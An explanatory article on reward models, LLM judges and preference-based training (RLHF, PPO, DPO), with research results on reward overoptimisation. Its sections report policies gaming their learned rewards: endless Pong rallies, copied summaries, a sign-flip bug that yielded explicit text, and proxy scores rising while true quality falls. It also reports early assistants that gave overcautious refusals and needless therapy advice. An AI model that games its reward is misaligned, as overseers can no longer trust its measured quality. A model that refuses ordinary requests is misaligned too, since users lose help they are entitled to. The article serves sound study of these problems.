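# Reward models, LLM judges and preference-based training of language models

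## Comparisons, scores and the model being trained

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text. Its developers first train it to continue documents and then to give answers that people prefer. The second stage requires telling better answers from worse ones, often millions of times, and people are too slow and too expensive to do all of that judging. Developers therefore use stand-ins. A reward model is a neural network that scores answers, and an LLM judge is a general language model instructed to compare or grade them. Some methods train the model directly on recorded choices between answers, without a separate scorer. Two problems recur in research on these tools. A model in training learns to exploit the errors of whatever scores it, and a judge's verdicts can be wrong even when they are perfectly consistent.

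### From continuing text to answering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 distinct tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

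A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The text a user gives the model is the prompt, and the text the model generates is the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which a base model might respond with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by applying the same next-token training to a much smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses. After fine-tuning, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

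Fine-tuning of this sort trains a model to imitate the responses in the collection. It makes those responses more probable but carries no information about which other responses are bad, or how bad. A model that imitates people also imitates their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of mistakes a model should know about but not copy. A coding assistant should recognise common programming errors so that it can fix them, but its own code should resemble the best code in its training data, which is rare. Similarly, a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Training a model to favour the wanted behaviour over everything else it has learned requires some signal about quality.

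For an arithmetic problem, the training signal can come from a formula that checks whether the answer is correct. Most requests can't be checked this way. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhymed couplets, and the other played on the fish's three-second memory. A formula could count rhymes, but training on that count would produce rhymes rather than good poems. A reader can still say which poem is better, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to deal with a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response drafts an apology with a new deadline, while the rejected one advises saying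 you were busy, on the grounds that professors have to deal with it. "Chosen" means only that a response is the better of the two, so both may be right or both wrong.

### From choices to scores

Turning a pile of choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of this research starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, notes, came from the matching of players in games. Each response has a score, and the chance that it wins a comparison depends on the gap:

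P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win 50% of the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time. Gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time.

The curve can be derived by assuming that a person's impression of each response is its score plus random noise, and that the person picks the response with the higher impression. Zeng and colleagues show that if the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under these assumptions, a split vote between two responses means they are close in quality.

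A scalar reward model, one that outputs only a number, is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a score. Training minimises −log sigmoid(chosen score − rejected score) over preference pairs. This loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Pairs that the model scores in the wrong order therefore cause most of the change in its parameters.

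Adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the formula's result, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Responses to different prompts can therefore have the same score but differ in quality, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measure. It recommends testing the model on pairs that were not used in training. If every rejected response in the training pairs is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

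*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and adds that real preferences often violate them. Preferences must be transitive. If majorities favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce the votes. One number must also capture everything that matters about a response, and preferences must not depend on who is judging. Two groups with opposite tastes produce the same even split, and so the same score gap of zero, as an indifferent population.

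### Reward weighed against drift

With a reward in hand, developers can train the language model against it. The model in training is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour through trial and reward. Training starts from a fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model. The standard objective is to maximise

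expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term is the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of (policy probability / reference probability) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy often produces responses that are very improbable under the reference model. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

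Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a policy that drifts from the reference model. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, so the policy should stay close to them. The penalty also preserves variety, because reward alone would push the policy towards a single top-scoring answer per prompt.

The objective has an exact solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

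Here Z is the sum of reference probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the distribution on the right the target, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ target). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second term is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals the target, so the target is the best policy.

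In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses. The first has probability 0.8 under the reference model and reward 0, and the second has probability 0.2 and reward 1.

| β | Weight of first response | Weight of second response | New probability of second | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 10.92 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

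At β = 1 the policy still gives the worse response most of the time, because shifting further toward the better one would add more divergence penalty than reward. Always giving the better, second response earns a reward of 1 but incurs a divergence penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61. Keeping the original policy yields 0.20, and the policy in the table yields 0.30.

Under this formula, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The best policy therefore stays the same, as do the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the procedure as updating beliefs, with the reference model as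 the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

Nobody can compute the solution for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^51 sequences of ten tokens. Training therefore approximates the solution. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the probability of responses that score high after the penalty for drift is subtracted. When the scores come from a model of human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO, a method from Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same formula to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

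The mathematics guarantees the best policy for the reward it is given. In practice, that reward is a proxy reward, an imperfect estimate of the quality developers care about. A small β lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors as easily as it learns from what the proxy gets right. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward by exploiting its errors. Past some point, true quality can fall while the proxy reward still rises, which is called overoptimisation.

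### Choosing the best of several

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. In the two-response example, the user sees the better response unless all n draws miss it, so its probability is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 0.59 with four draws, 0.83 with eight and 0.97 with sixteen. The drawback is that every answer requires n generations. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the top-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful rejection sampling runs typically use 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

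Best-of-n, like training, moves the distribution of answers away from the reference model, and researchers compare the two by how much reward each gains for a given divergence. Yang (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that any method whose trade-off between reward and divergence is comparable to the optimal one must end up close to the optimal solution. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the formula commonly used for the divergence of best-of-n, log(n) − (n − 1)/n, is not exact. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. It is safe to treat the formula as an upper bound, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) does. In the earlier goldfish example, with n = 16, the formula gives 1.84 and the true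 figure is 1.44.

Best-of-n and KL-regularised optimisation also need different things from a reward model. Sun argues that the Bradley–Terry model is not necessary, because later optimisation needs only the correct ranking of responses. This is true for best-of-n, where changing the scores does not change the winner as long as the order stays the same. But the KL-regularised solution depends on the size of each gap between scores relative to β, so two reward models that rank every response identically can still produce different policies.

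### Scorers and their two jobs

Scores do not have to come from a learned reward model. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, distinguish scalar reward models from generative ones, which write out a judgement, and from the implicit reward in a policy trained with a method such as DPO. An LLM judge also writes its verdict, but it is a general model that works from a prompt and needs no special training to score responses. A typical prompt gives the judge the user's question and two responses, and asks it to explain its comparison before declaring a winner or a tie. Low price is much of the appeal. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent.

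A checker is an ordinary program that decides whether an answer is right. If a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the checker compares its final number with 77. For code, the checker runs tests. Lambert gives the example of a Fibonacci function tested at inputs 0, 1 and 10, where passing all three tests earns a reward of 1 and failing any earns 0. A checker doesn't rely on subjective judgment, which can be wrong, but it covers only what someone thought to test. A function that returned the right values for those three inputs and wrong values for all others would also earn 1.

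Any of these scorers can supply the training signal or compare finished models, and the same error does very different damage in the two uses. Supplying the training signal here includes picking the winner in best-of-n and filtering data for fine-tuning.

Suppose every response deserves a score of zero, but a reward model gives 4 points to responses with some quirk, which make up one in a thousand of the reference model's responses. This error raises the reference model's average score by only 0.004. But training against the reward model at β = 0.5 multiplies the weight of each quirky response by e^8, or about 3,000, and the best policy under the objective produces the quirk 75% of the time. Training favours high-scoring responses, so a rare error can become the usual behaviour. A scorer's average accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to train against.

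When a judge is used to compare models, the dangerous errors are those that favour one model over another. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the wrong answer at random 20% of the time. A's measured win rate drops to 56%, but A still comes out ahead, and testing on more prompts makes that result more certain. If the judge instead favours long answers and model B writes longer ones, B may come out ahead, and more prompts will make the wrong result look more certain.

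When developers use the same judge to train and evaluate a policy, the judge's biases affect both. If the judge favours longer answers, the policy will tend to write longer answers, and the judge will then score the change as an improvement.

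## Reward models learned from human comparisons, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed the standard method of training on human preferences. The first experiments used simulated robots and video games, and experiments with language models followed two years later.

### Robots and Atari games

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program supplies the reward, such as the score in a game. Nobody knows how to write such a program for a robot learning to scramble an egg. A person can't watch and score every attempt either, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to predict how they would judge the rest.

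A contractor saw two clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equal or declined to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to respond. The reward model gave a number to every moment of a clip, and the sum of those numbers was the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

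The policy and the reward model trained in alternation:

1. The policy acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. Software cut pairs of clips from this recent behaviour and sent them to a person. It favoured pairs on which several separately trained copies of the reward model disagreed.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then trained on the updated rewards.

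Policies trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as policies trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human feedback beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because random driving rarely overtakes a car and people rewarded any progress towards doing so. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no built-in score, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour.

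Alternating between collecting comparisons and training the policy proved necessary. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. One Pong policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless identical rallies. If the comparisons had been drawn from the policy's current behaviour, a person would have seen those rallies and could have rated them lower.

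A year later Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations. They first trained the policy on the demonstrations, then counted every demonstration as better than anything the policy did, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019).

### How PPO changes a policy

Christiano and colleagues used two older algorithms to train their policies. A month after their paper, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which OpenAI and Anthropic went on to use for language models. Applied to a language model, one round of PPO works like this:

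1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the software subtracts the penalty for drifting from the reference model.
3. A second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The advantage of a token is, roughly, how much better things went than this estimate.
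4. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. It takes several such steps on the same batch.
5. The updated policy generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

The risk lies in the fourth step. Generating responses is expensive, so it pays to reuse a batch, but the advantages describe the policy that generated it, and repeated steps can push the new policy much too far. PPO therefore computes, for each token, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and maximises

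min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

Here "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and ε is usually about 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. Taking the minimum leaves the ratio unclipped when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so later steps can correct it.

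Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping, which is worse than random, and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. Clipping only limits how much the policy changes within a round, and the policy can still change a lot over hundreds of rounds, so language-model training also keeps the KL penalty.

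### A summariser that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Two tasks tested style by having the model continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. The other two were summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four outputs. The team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy improved.

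The KL penalty, which the 2017 experiments had not used, came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. When the team removed it, a policy rewarded only for positive sentiment produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

Five thousand comparisons were enough for the style tasks. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The team collected 60,000 labels for summaries, and the results looked even better. Labellers preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

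The policy had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, but it skipped greetings and other preamble. A program that simply copied the first three sentences won 55% of the Reddit comparisons against it and 60% of the news ones.

Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the copying policy's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on human summaries. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of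 four summaries about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers less than half the time. The reward model had learned the labellers' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

A coding error produced a starker example of a policy pursuing the wrong reward. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

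### One number from a language model

A largely overlapping team, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), tried again with better data in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which left time to check them. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The policy also started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written Reddit summaries, a starting point that Ziegler and colleagues had found greatly reduced copying.

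The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model. A language model turns its input text into a vector, or list of numbers, and its last layer converts that vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, researchers replace this layer with a linear head, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score for the whole response. In the GPT-2 version above, the vector has 1,280 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a head with 1,280 weights replaces a last layer with about 64 million. The head starts with random weights, but the layers below it can already process language, which is why tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough.

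The loss is −log sigmoid(chosen score − rejected score), from the Bradley–Terry model. In a toy model with two-number vectors, the chosen response has the vector (2, 1), the rejected response has (1, 3), and both weights in the head are 0.5.

| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62, 0.25 |
| Chosen score | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Rejected score | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Predicted chance that chosen wins | 38% | 53% |
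| Loss | 0.97 | 0.63 |

Before the training step, the model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. The step adds to the weights the difference between the two vectors, (1, −2), multiplied by the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, 0.62, and by a step size of 0.2. The second number was larger in the rejected response, so its weight falls by half. If the model had already given the right outcome a 95% probability, the change would have been about a twelfth as large. In real training, the same signal also adjusts the layers below the head.

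The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, although some of its advantage came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

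The reward model was itself biased towards longer summaries. When labellers made small edits that both improved and shortened a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model was much better at detecting changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

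The project used thousands of hours of labelling, and reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to spend the same effort on collecting excellent human-written summaries and training on those. Their result therefore shows that training on comparisons works better than imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but leaves open whether it works better than imitating very good ones.

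### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to a wide range of customer requests. They started from GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and hired about 40 contractors. Customers of OpenAI's API supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of the prompts for PPO.

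| Stage | Training prompts | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written response to imitate |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking saves labour because a person who has read the prompt once can order several responses. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team first shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it memorised the training data. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs and so contributed to up to eight separate updates. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging the loss over them. This also saved computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

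Policies of all three sizes were trained against a 6-billion-parameter reward model because training a 175-billion-parameter one was less stable. PPO ran for about 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or 500 rounds, with β set to 0.02. PPO made the policy worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. A stronger KL penalty did not fully reverse the decline and greatly reduced reward. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better, and the InstructGPT models were trained this way.

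Labellers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. GPT-3 had at least as much knowledge as the small model, but it often did not treat instructions as tasks to carry out. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, while the largest InstructGPT wrote the story. Training that InstructGPT model using PPO with pretraining text mixed in took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

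Labellers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To test the reward model, the team split labellers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The reward model predicted the choices of labellers it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of new labellers with 69.6%. It had therefore learned more than the habits of a few people, and it matched a labeller about as often as another labeller would. Slightly higher accuracy was still possible, since a model that always picked the majority's choice would match individual labellers between 73% and 84% of the time at this level of agreement, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs or spread over all of them.

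Most comparisons had only one labeller, so researchers could not tell from the data which prompts people disagreed on. Later research examined whose preferences a single score represents. The instructions given to labellers also affected the models. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied at length that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility.

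### Helpful against harmless

During training, OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness first, even when a request was harmful. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate data on harm for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the better response. They produced the harmlessness data by trying to provoke bad behaviour and picking the more harmful response. The first round yielded 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

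The two sets conflict, since the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A single model trained on a mixture could handle both, and larger models did this better.

Reinforcement learning then brought back the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Early policies responded to any remotely sensitive message with exaggerated caution, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to how they had collected the data. A flat refusal scores well on harmlessness and is easy to learn. Because workers always continued with the more harmful response, the conversations got steadily worse, and the reward model rarely saw a good answer to a bad request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person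 out of it. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have workers choose the best response instead. Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI*, also from Anthropic, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model's judgements for harmlessness.

Anthropic's labels were noisier than OpenAI's. The company did not filter workers by agreement, and its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The reward model could make similar mistakes. In one test, it scored an honest "I don't know" about US presidential elections far below a fluent explanation that gave the number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win).

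Bai and colleagues also alternated between collecting comparisons and training, as in the 2017 work, but at a slower pace. Roughly once a week for five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They reasoned that a reward model becomes unreliable at high scores because it has seen few responses that good, and that a trained policy supplies more of them. To check that the gain did not come only from more data, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another on an equally large mixture of early and late ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. The later comparisons were also harder for the reward model, whose accuracy was 74% on pairs from the first models and 67% on pairs from the weekly ones, where both responses were usually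 decent.

In another experiment, the team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores until roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors particular to that model. The test cannot detect errors that both reward models share.

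### What later pipelines kept

Much of this sequence is still standard. Lambert's 2025 text and the 2026 overview by Zeng and colleagues both describe supervised fine-tuning followed by training on preference pairs, with the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model and a KL penalty for the policy.

The separate reward model and PPO are now optional. Rafailov and colleagues called the combination "complex and often unstable" when they proposed DPO as a replacement. Language models now make many of the comparisons that only human labellers used to make, and for mathematics and code a checker can replace either.

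## What happens when a learned reward is pushed too far, 2022 to 2025

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing video game for points. It steered the boat in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored highly without finishing the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case, in which people wrote the reward by hand and got it wrong. Learned rewards can fail in the same way, and in earlier experiments they led to endless Pong rallies and copied summaries. From 2022, researchers began to measure how far a policy can be optimized for a learned reward before the policy gets worse.

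### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

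The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest of 10 responses. Of 100 responses, a description of a tornado scored highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold scores were −0.34 for the tornado and 0.48 for the sponge. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

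Gao and colleagues fitted these averages with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The scores start at zero, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. Roughly, a measures the early gain and b measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The curve peaks where its slope is zero.

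| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | a − 2bd | a − b − b log d |
| Value of d at the peak | a / (2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / (4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Value of d where the whole gain is gone | a / b | e^(a/b) |

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or a choice among about 150 responses. Halving b doubles the highest gold score and moves the peak to d = 4, which would take about 24 million responses per prompt. With a good enough reward model, best-of-n therefore becomes impractical before it starts to lower the gold score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

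The team chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and higher. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

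Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Simple noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, each extra proxy point would bring half a gold point on average, however high the score. The average gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall.

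### Stopping, retraining and combining reward models

The simplest remedy is to stop training when the gold score peaks. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. Real training has no gold score, so developers need fresh human judgements or some other independent test to find the peak.

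Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest responses, as Anthropic did weekly in 2022. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of b × d × log k. Two stages add 0.69bd, four add 1.39bd and eight add 2.08bd, so each further gain of 0.69bd requires doubling the number of labelling rounds. This assumes that a and b stay constant across stages, which the team did not test.

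Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. This ensemble gives a rough measure of uncertainty, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) names it as a practical defence against overoptimisation. In the earlier example, a quirk that appeared in one response in a thousand wrongly earned 4 points, and training at β = 0.5 raised it to 75% of all responses. If only one of five reward models makes this error, the average score for the quirk is 0.8, and the best policy produces it 0.5% of the time. Using the lowest of the five scores would remove the incentive. A variant that takes less computation averages the parameters of several reward models into a single network, so that only one has to run during training.

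Neither version helps much with an error that all the models share. If all five give the quirk 4 points, combining their scores still gives it 4 points, and models trained on the same comparisons tend to pick up the same biases. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" (cited in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*).

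### Later versions of the curves

Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to direct methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses is better than average by about σ√(2 log n). Choosing it costs a KL divergence of about log n, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Data sets a limit of the same kind. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. Leaving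 aside how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, the achievable gain grows as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where K is the KL divergence allowed. Allowing much more divergence than log M gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Extra data pays off extremely slowly: doubling the limit that 1,000 comparisons set would take a trillion.

The team tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score with noise-free labels, and about 95% when a third of the labels were flipped at random. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fit almost as well. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. The team did not train a policy, so the rule has not yet been tested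 with PPO.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing and rated them on the Elo scale used for chess players, with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as the gold standard. One policy, trained against a judge that reasons before its verdict, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Another policy, trained against the same model used as a judge without special preparation, was at 542 at that step. Which judge looks better can therefore depend on when training stops.

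### When a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues asked what a proxy would need to be like for optimising it never to do harm. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that

proxy reward of A < proxy reward of B, and true reward of A > true reward of B

Moving from A to B then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

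This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the second proxy and has a true value of 0.5. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time scores only 0.4 but has a true value of 1.4. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that can choose actions with any probability, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives every policy the same value.

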